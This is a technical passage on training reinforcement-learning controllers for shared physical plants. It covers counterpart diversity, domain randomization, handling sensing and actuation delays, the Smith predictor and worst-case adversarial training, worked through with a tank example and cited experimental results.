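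Controllers trained on varied plants still need to train with varied partners. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of variation in a foraging game where both players had to reach the same goal. Agents that trained with copies of themselves in many environments adapted well to new environments but earned less reward with new partners. Agents that also trained with a population of partners earned about twice as much reward when both the environment and the partner were new. They also scored highest of the six types of agent compared in a test with 73 people in Overcooked.

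Zhang and colleagues measured a population's diversity by how often its members choose different actions in the same situation. Their population scored 0.299, while a rival method's population scored 0.429 and produced weaker agents. The stronger agents also trained in many kitchens and learned to predict what would happen next, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the population. Still, it suggests that an engineer shouldn't select counterparts by a general diversity score. Differences in gain, delay and operating mode matter more in a feedback loop than how often two controllers choose different actions.

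Self-play takes the opposite approach and fills the simulator with copies of the learned controller. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy for 1.6 billion simulated kilometres without any human driving data. Their simulator, Gigaflow, generated 42 years of driving experience per hour on a machine with eight graphics processors. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) reports that the resulting policy drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between collisions or departures from the road. It also reports that an attempt to reproduce the approach with other software did not reach that performance.

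These results come from more than self-play. *TerraZero* (2026) describes Gigaflow as combining self-play with domain randomization, and *SHRED* (2026) says that its cars, pedestrians and cyclists all share the same equations of motion and the same network. Extra inputs to the network vary how each of them behaves. Such traffic can include cautious and aggressive drivers, but it doesn't include a vehicle that responds to commands with a different lag, which is the kind of difference that reduces a stability margin.

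Training by self-play also doesn't always work better than training in simpler traffic. *DriveZero* (2026) compares a policy trained by self-play with one that was the only learned driver in its simulator, and finds no consistent advantage for self-play across six evaluations, even with twice as many training updates. For driving among people, *SPACeR* (2025) notes that policies that maximise reward can drift away from human behaviour, so that people can't coordinate with them safely. One response is to add human data, as Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) do in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*.

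Self-play, or training a controller beside copies of itself, can be the right choice for a fleet of identical controllers. It would expose the instability of four identical tank controllers with a delay of 0.2 seconds, which training a single controller would not. Copies of one policy also have to divide the total gain equally, so the split can't differ between training runs. The controllers are no longer identical when an older version stays in service beside a new one, or when another company connects its equipment. An engineer can keep the benefits of self-play by training beside copies in some runs and other counterparts in the rest.

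### What to randomise, and how widely

Domain randomization trains one policy to do well on average over simulator runs whose parameters are redrawn at random each time. Robotics engineers use it to cover uncertainty about the plant, such as its mass or friction. The simulator should also randomize the counterparts, and for each run it can draw how many there are, which are switched on, their gains and delays, and the mode each is in.

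The handover experiment shows one way to choose what to vary. After finding that the partner's start time caused most of the failures, Khoshnazar and colleagues added a rule that kept the partner's hand still for a random time of up to one second. The robot received no signal of how long the wait would be. After 300 more training updates, its success with unfamiliar scripted partners rose from 31% to 80% in both runs, compared with 35% and 41% after the same extra training without the random wait. Success with a prompt partner did not fall. The improvement was about as large when the partner's policy stayed frozen, which is useful on a plant where nobody can retrain another company's controller.

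Changing one property at a time finds sensitive parameters efficiently, but it misses those that cause trouble only when they change together, as the spinning satellite's two gains did. The simulator should therefore sample several properties at once.

Counterparts should also change during a run. A policy with memory can infer what kind of partner it has and adapt. In the agents that Zhang and colleagues trained, a simple classifier could predict the partner's level of training from the agent's internal state, and its accuracy improved as the game went on. If counterparts never change within a run, training rewards a policy for identifying its partner once and never revising that conclusion. On the tank, if a policy had identified a helpful counterpart and raised its gain to 2, that gain would be too high as soon as the counterpart tripped.

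Allowing for a wide range of counterparts can reduce performance, as in the tank example. With a delay of 1 second and k₂ anywhere between 0 and 2, the learned controller's gain must stay below 1.57. If the engineer also wants a gain margin of 6 dB with the counterpart switched off, the limit is 0.785. With the learned gain at that limit and the counterpart running at k₂ = 2, the steady error under a constant outflow is 44% larger than with a learned gain of 2. The handover robot's performance did not suffer in this way, perhaps because the robot could watch its partner and wait.

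Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, give a theory of how wide the range should be for linear plants with a quadratic cost. They assume that an engineer has run N experiments with random inputs and fitted a model, and they compare three ways to design a controller from it:

- treat the fitted model as exact;
- minimise the average cost over a range of models, which is domain randomization;
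- minimise the worst shortfall from the best possible cost over that range, which is robust control.

One of their examples shows the danger of treating the fitted model as exact. The plant multiplies its state by 1.05 at every step, but the fitted model uses 1.01. A controller designed for the model subtracts 0.0424 times the state, which leaves a factor of 1.0076, so the state still grows. Minimising the average cost over a range of models that includes the true plant rules out any controller that fails on part of that range, because its average cost is infinite.

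Fujinami and colleagues propose drawing the parameters uniformly from the fitted model's confidence region, the set that contains the true parameters with a chosen high probability. Their bound on the extra cost includes a term proportional to the variance of the draw, so doubling the width of the range quadruples that term. As the number of experiments N grows, the confidence region shrinks just fast enough for the total extra cost to fall in proportion to 1/N. This is the best possible rate, and designing for the fitted model also achieves it. In simulations of a three-state plant, domain randomization and robust control both needed fewer experiments to find a stabilising controller than designing for the fitted model did, and domain randomization then improved faster than robust control.

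The proof for domain randomization covers only very narrow ranges. In the example above, it limits the width of the range to about 2 × 10⁻¹³, whereas Fujinami and colleagues note that a single controller can stabilise every plant with a factor between 0.3 and 1.8. Their explanation of why domain randomization helps when data are scarce is based on simulations. The theory also assumes that the simulator's family of models includes the true plant, and they leave the case where it does not as an open question.

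That assumption can fail on a shared plant. If an engineer runs the experiments with a counterpart active, the fit for the tank centres on a leak of 2, and each further experiment shrinks the confidence region around that value. The region soon excludes zero, the correct value when the counterpart is off, so more data would make the policy less prepared for the counterpart switching off. The range for a counterpart therefore has to account for what its owner may do to it, including switching it off, as well as the statistical uncertainty of a fit.

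### Counterparts outside the sample

Training on random draws makes good behaviour likely with counterparts similar to those drawn, but guarantees nothing about others, even those within the sampled range. Suppose an engineer picks twenty random values of k₂ between 0 and 2 and trains the controller on only those, with a delay of 1 second. A learned gain of 1.7 is unstable only when k₂ is below 0.2, which is a tenth of the range. There is a 12% chance that none of the twenty values falls in that tenth.

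Drawing new values for every run makes it unlikely that training will miss the problem entirely, but the problem may still barely affect the reward. With the counterpart off, the oscillation at a gain of 1.7 takes about 12 seconds to double. If each training run lasts ten seconds, it ends before the error has doubled, and a few slightly worse runs have little effect on the average. Longer runs help, as does a penalty for growing oscillations. An engineer can also search for the worst counterpart instead of relying on random draws to include it.

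The algorithm that Fujinami and colleagues use skips any plant that the current controller doesn't stabilise when it computes an update, because the gradient of the cost is infinite for that plant. They report that the algorithm works in their experiments but have no proof that it converges. A plant that the starting controller doesn't stabilise has no influence on the updates until changes made for the other plants happen to stabilise it. Anyone using this method should check that the final controller stabilises every sampled plant.

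Testing the two ends of a range isn't enough either. Give the learned controller a gain of 2 and a delay of 0.7 seconds, which is stable when it is alone on the tank. Then add a weak counterpart with a gain of 0.5 and vary the delay in the counterpart's measurements:

| Counterpart's delay | Tank |
|---|---|
| below 0.44 s | stable |
| 0.44 to 1.72 s | unstable |
| 1.72 to 3.03 s | stable |

The tank is stable when the counterpart's delay is 0.2, 2 or 2.8 seconds but unstable when it is 1 second, so a test of only the first three delays would miss the instability. The tank starts to oscillate at about 2 radians per second. As the counterpart's delay grows, its push at that frequency alternates between opposing the movement and adding to it.

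Results outside the sampled range depend on how different the new counterpart is. The handover robot, trained with random waits of up to one second, still succeeded in 77% of attempts in one run and 56% in the other when scripted partners started later than that. When trained without the random waits, it had managed 24% and 11%. But it succeeded in only 2% of attempts in one run and none in the other with a partner that released the parcel only after the robot had held still, and that withdrew for good if the robot moved the parcel more than 3 centimetres too early.

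Khoshnazar and colleagues then trained the robot beside a learned partner that also waited for it to hold still. With that partner, success rose from 25% to 79% in one run and from 40% to 88% in the other. With the scripted partner, which withdrew under a rule that the training simulator did not include, success reached only 3.5% and 1.5%.

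## Training for delay in sensing and actuation

Delay directly reduces stability margin, and it is easy to leave out of a simulator. Most standard simulators pause the simulated plant while the policy computes its action, but a real plant keeps moving. Unlike many other parts of the sim-to-real gap, delay can be estimated before training by adding up the delay from each source.

### The delay budget

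Take a controller that acts every 20 milliseconds. It holds each command until the next tick, so the command in force is on average 10 ms old. Suppose that computing the action takes another 10 ms and that the network needs 20 ms in total to bring the measurement in and carry the command out. At a crossover frequency of 10 radians per second, the budget is:

| Source | Delay | Phase lag at 10 rad/s |
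|---|---|---|
| Holding each command | 10 ms | 5.7° |
| Computing the action | 10 ms | 5.7° |
| Communication | 20 ms | 11.5° |
| Total | 40 ms | 23° |

An integrating plant such as the tank has 90 degrees of phase margin without delay, and the 40 ms delay reduces this to 67 degrees. Adding a counterpart with the same gain and delay doubles the crossover frequency to 20 radians per second. The delay then removes 46 degrees, leaving a margin of 44 degrees, just below the customary minimum of 45.

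A large network's computing time can make up most of the total delay. Zhu, Khalil and colleagues (2026) report in *Learning to Act While Waiting* that one widely used robot model with billions of parameters takes about 100 ms to generate an action on a consumer graphics processor, and that others take over 300 ms. With 100 ms of computing, the total delay rises to 130 ms and the phase lag it causes rises to 74 degrees. With 300 ms of computing, the phase lag is 189 degrees and the loop is unstable.

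The average delay can also be misleading. Wikman, Proutiere and Broman (2026), in *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays*, timed 100,000 round trips over a university library's WiFi at lunchtime, in steps of 8 ms. The median was one step, but the 99th percentile was 16 steps (128 ms) and the longest was 49 (392 ms). The long delays came in bursts, which matters for stability because a burst can give an oscillation time to grow.

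*Reinforcement Learning with Random Delays* (Ramstedt, Bouteiller et al., 2020) suggests measuring the total delay on a real system by having the plant return, with each measurement, the time stamp of the last command it applied. The controller looks up that command in its own log, so the clocks don't need to be synchronised.

### Why delay breaks the Markov assumption

Most reinforcement learning algorithms assume a Markov decision process, in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of everything that follows. A delayed measurement can't serve as that state because it leaves out the effect of recent actions. Suppose the tank's policy receives a measurement showing that the level was 1 cm too high 0.4 seconds ago. If the policy has been draining the tank since then, the level may already be right, and if it has done nothing, the level is still too high. The best action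 is different in each case, but a policy whose only input is the measurement can't distinguish them, so it tends to correct the same error twice.

The standard remedy is to add the missing commands to the policy's input. With a delay of Δ steps, the augmented state is

(s(t−Δ), a(t−Δ), …, a(t−1))

where s is the last measured state and the a's are the commands sent since. In the tank, the present level is the old level plus the flow commanded in the meantime. *Delayed homomorphic reinforcement learning for environments with delayed feedback* (2026) restates a result from 2003 that the enlarged problem is an ordinary Markov decision process with the same optimum as the delayed one. Any standard algorithm can therefore work on it.

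On a shared plant, the list of past commands includes the policy's own commands but not its counterparts'. If a counterpart reacts immediately to the current level by a fixed rule, the policy can still infer the counterpart's flow. If the counterpart has a delay or an internal state, the policy also needs older measurements or a direct record of the counterpart's actions. *Structural Equivalence and Learning Dynamics in Delayed MARL* (2026) accordingly lets each agent have its own type and length of delay.

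The augmented state also doesn't replace information that hasn't arrived yet. Liotet (2023), in *Delays in Reinforcement Learning*, proves that longer delays lower the best reward a policy can achieve. How much they lower it depends on how predictable the plant is. Wikman and colleagues point out that, in theory, a delay doesn't lower the reward at all if the plant is deterministic and the policy has a perfect model, because the policy can calculate the present state. At the other extreme, if someone flips a coin at every step and the policy is rewarded for naming the current face, a one-step delay halves the policy's reward.

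In a simulated running robot, an algorithm designed for constant delays scored 8,159 with a delay of 3 steps and 5,774 with a delay of 21 steps. When Wikman and colleagues added random noise of 20% to the robot's actions, the same increase in delay cut the score from 4,929 to 1,776. Another automated system on the plant has a similar effect to this noise if the policy can't predict it.

### Augmented states and recurrent memory

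In an early experiment, Ramstedt and colleagues delayed every action by one step on their simplest task and trained a common algorithm, soft actor-critic, with and without the list of past commands as input. The algorithm learned the task when it received both the measurements and the past commands, but its results were near random with the measurements alone.

Some tasks are less sensitive to delay. In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning under Random Observation Delays*, Karamzade, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested a policy that treated the latest available image as current, using four simulated robot-arm tasks. With delays of up to 5 steps, the policy succeeded in at least 99% of attempts on three tasks and 69% on the fourth. With delays of about 20 steps, it still closed a drawer every time, but its success rates on the other three tasks fell to 25%, 12% and 5%.

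The augmented state is easy to implement and suits short, fixed delays, but it can become large. A simulated humanoid with 17 joint commands needs 340 extra inputs for a delay of 20 steps. In a problem with ten possible actions, a delay of five steps multiplies the number of states by 100,000, so learning can become very slow.

A recurrent network replaces the fixed list with an internal memory, which it updates with each new measurement and its own previous action. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (Alves Neto, 2026) recommends this for systems with many agents, where explicit lists grow too large. The engineer doesn't have to choose the history length in advance, but training takes more computation and is sensitive to details such as how the algorithm divides the recorded sequences.

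Another approach gives extra information only to the critic, the part of the training algorithm that estimates future reward. *Can Hindsight Critics Guide Delayed Actors?* (2026) reports that this can improve learning. The trained policy still acts on delayed measurements, so the phase lag in the loop is unchanged.

Zhu and colleagues used the augmented state to fine-tune a large model on a real two-armed robot. The robot can't wait for the model without pausing, so the model computes the next sequence of actions while the robot carries out the current one. Standard reinforcement learning does badly in this arrangement because the new actions start from a state that the model has not seen. Zhu and colleagues trained a small additional policy to steer the large model, and gave it two more inputs:

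- the actions that the robot was already committed to carrying out during the computation;
- a newer observation, taken partway through. The large model first processes images and language and only then generates actions, so the small policy can wait for the second stage.

On three tasks, including plugging in a power connector and putting a shoe into a narrow bag, success rose from around 40% to nearly 100% in 100 to 125 attempts. Without the extra inputs, the same algorithm struggled to reach 80% on two tasks and took almost twice as long on the third. The committed actions accounted for most of the gain. A version with these actions but without the newer observation did about as well on two tasks but did not reach a high success rate on the third.

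### Random delays

When the delay varies, the simplest remedy is to randomize it during training, as with any other uncertain parameter. Alves Neto notes that this requires no change to the policy or the algorithm, though it usually takes more training. The simulated delays should resemble those on the real network. If the simulator picks a new delay at every step, long delays rarely last, and the training data will contain few bursts like those on the library WiFi. It also helps to include the age of each measurement in the policy's input. With a total gain of 4, the tank is stable at a delay of 0.2 seconds but not at 0.4, and a policy that receives the delay as an input can learn to lower its gain when the network slows down.

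Karamzade and colleagues tested how well such training carries over to a different mix of delays. They trained four methods with delays drawn evenly from 0 to 20 steps, then tested them with delays of 0 to 10, 10 to 20, and close to 10. Their own method, which predicts the current state, did much better with short delays and only slightly worse with long ones. Two of the others hardly improved with shorter delays, and one of those two did much worse with longer ones. No test used delays longer than 20 steps, so the results don't show how the methods handle delays longer than any they were trained on.

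Padding turns a random delay into a constant one, so the policy's commands take effect at a predictable time. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays*, do this by holding back every measurement until it is as old as the longest possible delay. With random delays of up to 10 steps, the padded policy scored 937 at balancing a simulated pendulum, compared with 935 for the same algorithm under a constant delay of 10. A constant delay also simplifies the stability calculation, because there is only one phase lag to allow for.

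Padding makes every measurement as late as the worst one. On the library WiFi, padding to the 99th percentile turns a typical delay of 8 ms into 128 ms, which raises the phase lag at 10 radians per second from 5 degrees to 73. Suppose two ordinary controllers share a tank, each with a gain of 2, and usually receive measurements after 0.05 seconds but occasionally after 0.4. Padding both to 0.4 seconds would make the tank permanently unstable to guard against a rare delay.

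Wikman and colleagues avoid this with a policy that sends a table of actions, with one row for each possible arrival time. A buffer at the plant picks the row that matches the actual delay. To fill in the table, the policy assumes that its previous messages had the same delay as the current one, which works well when delays come in bursts. With the library delays, the running robot scored 8,369 under this method, compared with 4,159 under the best alternative.

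Part of that lead came from the long delays that Wikman and colleagues assumed when padding the competing methods. When they also tried shorter assumed delays for those methods, their own method was still the best in 15 of 25 comparisons. A padded method may therefore do better with a shorter delay limit, if it can handle the occasional message that arrives after the limit.

### Predicting the current state

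The remaining remedy is to calculate the current state explicitly. The controller starts from its last measurement and runs a model of the plant forward through the commands it has sent since. The method of Karamzade and colleagues also handles measurements that arrive out of order, by going back to the time of the late measurement and recalculating from there. They compared it with a version that had the same kind of learned model but received the measurements as ordinary inputs, in the order they arrived. With delays of up to 10 steps, explicit prediction scored 4,985 on the running robot, and the other version scored 1,960. On a simpler hopping robot, the other version did slightly better.

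Prediction errors accumulate because each predicted step starts from the one before. When Lee and colleagues tested a method that repeats one-step predictions, its score on the running robot fell from 4,569 to 1,378 as the maximum delay rose from 5 to 20 steps. On the pendulum, which has only four state variables, its score fell only from 964 to 934. The padded policy scored just 567 on the pendulum at the longest delay, so prediction can be the better choice when the plant is simple enough to model well.

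On a shared plant, the model also has to include the counterparts. Suppose a controller with a gain of 2 and a delay of 1 second learned its model beside a counterpart with the same gain and no delay. In that model, the counterpart removes most of any error within a second, so the controller multiplies the old measurement by e⁻², or 0.14, before adding the effect of its own commands. With the counterpart running, errors decay with a time constant of 0.25 seconds. If someone switches the counterpart off, the controller still scales down the measurement as if the counterpart were running. The loop remains stable, but its time constant rises to about 6 seconds.

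A policy trained on augmented states or with recurrent memory can develop the same weakness even without an explicit model, because it also has to learn how past commands lead to the present state.

### The Smith predictor

The Smith predictor is a classical controller that contains a model of the plant and of the delay. If both are exact, the delay drops out of the feedback loop. Control engineers have long known that the predictor is sensitive to errors in these models, and *Analysis and controller-design of time-delay systems using TDS-CONTROL. A tutorial and manual* (2023) stresses that the loop is stable in practice only if the delay estimate is accurate.

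The tank shows how accurate it has to be. Let the delay be 0.4 seconds. An ordinary controller is then unstable at any gain above 3.9. A Smith predictor instead estimates the present level as

x̂(t) = x(t − 0.4) + (all the flow it has commanded in the last 0.4 s)

and applies u = −10x̂. With an exact model, the error decays as if there were no delay, despite the gain of 10. Now let the actual delay differ from the assumed 0.4 seconds. The tank stays stable if the actual delay is between about 0.25 and 0.55 seconds, but at 0.6 seconds it oscillates with growing amplitude. It also does so at 0.2 seconds, so a faster network can make this loop unstable. When measurements arrive earlier than expected, they already include some of the recent commands, and the predictor counts those commands a second time.

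For a gain of k, the tank is stable whenever the assumed delay is wrong by less than about 1.48/k seconds. With a gain of 2, that is 0.74 seconds, so a predictor set for 0.4 seconds would tolerate an actual delay of up to about 1.14 seconds. The ordinary controller with the same gain tolerates only 0.785 seconds. A designer can therefore use prediction either to tolerate more delay or to raise the gain, and a reward for small errors favours the higher gain.

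Other controllers on the same plant reduce the tolerance further. If a second copy of the controller with a gain of 10 also runs on the tank, and each copy counts only its own commands, the range of safe delays shrinks to about 0.33–0.47 seconds. With a third copy, the tank is unstable even if the delay is exactly 0.4 seconds. Each copy could include the others' commands in its prediction, which would make the compensation exact again, but only until someone adds a controller or changes the settings of an existing one.

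*Control compensation based on upper bound delay in networked control systems* notes that the Smith predictor is designed for constant delays and may perform poorly when they vary, and proposes using an estimate based on the longest delay. *Optimal Estimation with Sensor Delay* (2022) points out that the Smith predictor can't stabilise an unstable plant, although it can control a single integrator such as the tank. A learned predictor that restarts from every new measurement may be able to stabilise an unstable plant, but any error in the measurement still grows during the delay. With the X-29's unstable pole of 6 radians per second, an error grows by 27% over 40 ms and about sevenfold over 330 ms.

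### Lost reward and lost stability

Almost all the experiments above report reward or success rates, which can fall without any loss of stability, as in the tank that became slow when its counterpart was off. The opposite can also happen. Consider two ordinary tank controllers, each tested alone with a delay of 0.2 seconds. The cost is the total squared error after a sudden disturbance:

| Gain (per second) | Cost | Phase margin | Gain margin | Further delay before instability |
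|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.337 | 61° | 9.9 dB | 0.43 s |
| 5 | 0.341 | 33° | 3.9 dB | 0.11 s |

The two controllers' costs differ by about 1%, so comparing their rewards would barely distinguish them. Only the first meets the usual requirement of a 6 dB gain margin and a 45-degree phase margin, and only the first would be stable if an identical copy of it were added to the plant.

Alves Neto finds that most delay-aware methods have evidence of better performance but no stability guarantee. Some guarantees exist for linear loops. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Smith-Predictor Delay Compensation* (2026) gives a condition under which a loop with a Smith predictor remains stable when both the plant model and the assumed delay are wrong. The size of the mismatch, multiplied by how strongly the loop responds to it, must stay below one at every frequency. The condition applies to stable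 plants with constant delays. *From classical to Networked Control* (2020) proves a similar result for an uncertain plant whose packet delays vary within known bounds.

For a neural policy, such conditions hold only near an operating point, if at all. An engineer should therefore measure the remaining delay margin as well as the reward, first with the other automated systems running and again after changing them. If the policy predicts the current state, the test should include delays shorter than those in training.

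## Training against worst-case disturbances and counterparts

Random draws of the plant and its counterparts can miss the worst combination. Robust reinforcement learning looks for the worst case deliberately. It treats training as a game between the policy and an adversary, a second agent that can choose any disturbance or plant change within a stated set. The policy μ maximises the expected total reward and the adversary ν minimises it:

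max over μ, min over ν, of E[ Σ r(sₜ, aₜ, bₜ) ]

Here sₜ is the state, aₜ is the policy's action and bₜ is the adversary's action. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) notes that such a game always has an equilibrium if the states and actions are finite in number. At an equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy.

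### The alternating algorithm

Training against worst-case disturbances came from control theory. *Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Morimoto and Doya, 2000) trained a policy to swing up a simulated pendulum against a learned disturbance. The pendulum weighed 1 kg in training, and the policy could still swing it up when it weighed 3 kg and had thirty times the friction. A standard policy failed that test, although it needed fewer swings on the original pendulum.

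Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, extended the idea to neural policies. Their algorithm alternates between two phases:

1. Hold the adversary fixed and train the policy for a set number of updates.
2. Hold the policy fixed and train the adversary for a set number of updates.

The adversary has to keep learning because a policy can specialise to a fixed adversary, just as it can to a single counterpart. In five simulated tasks, the adversary pushed on chosen points such as a robot's feet. When the pole on a cart was already tilting, the adversary learned to push it further the same way. In tests without any disturbance, the best adversarially trained policy for a running robot scored 5,444, compared with 5,093 after ordinary training, and the best for a two-legged walker scored 5,854, compared with 5,418. On two other tasks the scores were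 about equal. The adversarially trained policies also coped better with changes in mass and friction.

### From the game to a stability margin

These are all scores, and a better score under disturbance isn't yet a margin. For linear plants with quadratic costs, H-infinity control supplies the missing step. Take the tank with a gain of 2 and no delay, and let the adversary add a flow w:

dx/dt = −2x + w

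The adversary maximises ∫(x² − γ²w²)dt, which rewards errors x in the level and penalises the adversary's own flow w, with γ setting the weight of the penalty. If the adversary can never make this integral positive when starting from zero error, then ∫x²dt is at most γ²∫w²dt for every possible w. This means γ bounds the L2 gain from flow to level, which is the largest ratio of output size to input size when a signal's size is the square root of its energy.

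The adversary's best flow is w = Px/γ², where P satisfies P²/γ² − 4P + 1 = 0. This equation has a real solution only if γ is at least 0.5. When γ is exactly 0.5, the best flow is w = 2x, which cancels the controller's output. If the flow is penalized any less, the adversary's score has no upper limit.

The small gain theorem gives a stability margin from this bound. Zhang, Hu and Başar (2019) explain in *Policy Optimization for H2 Linear Control with H∞ Robustness Guarantee* that if the L2 gain is below γ, the loop stays stable when any stable system with gain below 1/γ is connected from its output back to its disturbance input. A counterpart that measures the level and adds a flow is connected in this way. For a linear loop, the L2 gain is the peak of the frequency response, so an engineer can calculate it directly. The table gives the loop's L2 gain for a learned controller with a gain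 of 2 whose own measurements arrive late.

| Learned controller's delay | L2 gain from flow to level | Counterparts safe at any delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 0.2 s | 0.50 s | gain below 2 |
| 0.4 s | 0.75 s | gain below 1.33 |
| 0.7 s | 5.0 s | gain below 0.20 |

The last row explains why the weak counterpart could destabilise the tank, although it did so only at intermediate delays. Its gain of 0.5 exceeded 0.20, the worst-case limit across all delays, so at least one delay was bound to destabilise the tank.

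The L2 gain also distinguishes the two controllers with a 0.2-second delay and gains of 2.5 and 5, whose average costs differed by only 1%. Their L2 gains are 0.40 and 0.47, respectively. The first is safe with any counterpart up to its own strength, the second only with counterparts less than half as strong as itself.

Training can produce a bound of this kind without an adversary. Risk-sensitive control minimises the average of an exponential of the cost, which gives extra weight to bad runs. Zhang, Hu and Başar restate a 1988 result that this objective is finite only for controllers with an L2 gain below 1/√β, where β is the weight on risk.

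### When training destabilises the loop

An ordinary linear-quadratic cost goes to infinity as the controller approaches instability, so small steps that lower it keep the controller stable. The worst-case cost, however, can remain finite up to the boundary of the region where the L2 bound holds, so a step that lowers it may cross that boundary.

Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the alternating algorithm can do this even with exact gradients. Their example has one state, which each time step multiplies by

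2.7 − 0.45g + 0.15h

where g is the policy's gain and h is the adversary's. The loop is stable when this factor is between −1 and 1. The policy minimises the sum of x² + (gx)² − 2.07(hx)², and the adversary maximises it.

Training can fail in either phase. With g = 4.6 and no adversary, the factor is 0.63 and the loop is stable. When the adversary starts learning, it raises h past 2.47 and the state grows without bound. The growing state adds more to the adversary's score than its effort subtracts, so the score does not limit the growth.

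Starting from g = 6.6, the adversary finds a finite best response, h = −2.56, and the loop remains stable. The problem arises when the policy trains against this frozen adversary. At first the adversary's push works against the policy, but as g falls, the same push begins to help stabilise the plant. The policy saves effort by reducing its gain further, and its score also improves with the effort the adversary spends. Below g = 3.78 the policy can no longer stabilise the plant alone and depends on the adversary, as a policy can come to depend on a helpful counterpart. Below g = 2.92 the loop is unstable even with the adversary's help.

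Any gain from 3.78 to 8.22 stabilises this plant, but only gains from about 4.95 to 6.66 also meet the L2 bound that the game requires. The remedy is to start training inside the narrower range and update the policy only one small step at a time, training the adversary to its best response before each step. Zhang, Hu and Başar prove that every controller along the way then keeps the bound and that the gain converges to the equilibrium, 5.50. If the starting controller doesn't meet the bound, an engineer can first adjust it to reduce its L2 gain. In their simulations, simpler schedules often worked when training started from a controller that met the bound, but not always. The proof covers linear plants with every state measured, so for a neural policy it is a guide to good practice and not a guarantee.

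### Choosing what the adversary controls

A force on the plant is the easiest adversary to build, and Pinto and colleagues argue that it can represent many modelling errors. But they cap the size of the force, and no capped flow can make a stable linear tank unstable, however the adversary times it. The tank controller with a gain of 5 and a delay of 0.2 seconds would keep the level within limits against any such flow, yet adding an identical controller would destabilise the tank. The adversary in the H-infinity game has no cap, so its flow can grow with the error, as a counterpart's does.

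Designing a controller against an adversary that pushes on the plant can also reduce the delay margin. Suppose an engineer leaves delay out of the model and designs the tank controller by solving the game with a penalty on control effort, so that the score is ∫(x² + u² − γ²w²)dt. The best gain is 1/√(1 − 1/γ²), which rises as γ gets smaller and the adversary gets stronger.

| γ | Best gain (per second) | Delay margin |
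|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 1.00 | 1.57 s |
| 2 | 1.15 | 1.36 s |
| 1.25 | 1.67 | 0.94 s |
| 1.1 | 2.40 | 0.65 s |
| 1 or less | no solution | – |

The controller resists the flow by raising its gain, which reduces its delay margin, but the model does not penalise this loss. The simulator for a shared plant therefore has to include realistic delays before worst-case training begins.

The second option is to let the adversary change the plant's parameters. Pinto and colleagues suggest this as one of the "super-powers" a simulated adversary can have, such as suddenly changing friction or mass. In the tank, the adversary could choose the delay or switch the counterpart off. This option suits cases where an engineer can list the uncertainties and give a range for each.

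The third is a counterpart that measures the plant and reacts. If the only limit on it is its L2 gain, training has to allow for counterparts that nobody would install. The worst one for the tank adds inflow when the level is too high, whereas a real level controller reduces it. An engineer can make the adversary more realistic by giving it the structure of the installed equipment and letting it choose only the gain, delay and mode. The policy then loses the small-gain guarantee for other kinds of counterpart, so this restriction only makes sense if the operator controls what connects to the plant.

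### Adversaries that are too strong or too weak

Learning to upset a plant is often easier than learning to control one, and a policy learns little from an adversary that always wins. *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019) found that policies trained in a purely zero-sum game did poorly on both safety and efficiency, probably because the adversary became too strong for the policy to recover. Giving the adversary a partly cooperative reward and averaging over past strategies produced much more consistent policies, but they still drove more conservatively than a policy trained without an adversary.

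Adversarial training can reduce robustness. Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint*, tested policies on 100 combinations of masses. The table gives the percentage of successful runs. NR-MDP is another adversarial method.

| Training | Pendulum | Double pendulum | Running robot | Hopping robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59.2 | 36.3 | 66.7 | 14.6 |
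| NR-MDP | 71.2 | 26.9 | 46.8 | 12.9 |
| Alternating algorithm | 72.8 | 40.6 | 82.5 | 20.4 |
| With L2-gain constraint | 77.1 | 44.1 | 87.3 | 38.4 |

NR-MDP did worse than ordinary training on three of the four tasks. The last row is Zhai and colleagues' method. It trains a third network to approximate a Lyapunov function, an energy-like measure of the state, and penalises both players for updates that would worsen the L2 gain. This restrains the adversary without fixing its strength in advance. The constraint is only a penalty during training, so the finished policy isn't guaranteed to meet the bound.

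Another approach is to make the adversary stronger as the policy improves. *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2022) does this by restraining the adversary and adjusting the restraint during training.

A weak adversary is hard to notice because training goes smoothly and the scores look good. With zero strength, it adds nothing to ordinary training. It can also be weak because it has learned too little, and then the worst result it finds is better than the true worst case. Pinto and colleagues checked for this by freezing each finished policy and training a new adversary against it. On a shared plant, the same check would use a new counterpart and compare stability margins as well as rewards. This check can reveal real weaknesses but can't prove that there are none.

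### RobustRLlib

Most of these experiments tested a method on the kind of disturbance it was designed for. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) reports a much broader comparison. Its library contains 17 robust algorithms and 6 standard ones, which were tested under 273 perturbation configurations. Some of the algorithms learn by interacting with a simulator, and others learn from a fixed set of recorded data.

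The main comparison covers 14 robust and 6 standard algorithms on walking, manipulation, navigation and driving tasks, with 220 configurations across four levels of severity. For most algorithms, Chen and colleagues trained five policies per task, froze them and tested each for 20 episodes per configuration. On a scale where 0 is roughly a random policy and 100 a very good one, the robust algorithms scored 10.3 points higher than the standard ones at the mildest level and 5.1 points higher at the most severe. Both groups' scores fell as severity increased.

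Part of this lead comes from the underlying learning algorithms. The family of methods that includes force adversaries and domain randomization scored 9.6 points above the average standard algorithm, but only 6.6 above the algorithms it builds on. One method that learns from rewritten recorded data scored 0.1 points below its base algorithm, a difference indistinguishable from zero.

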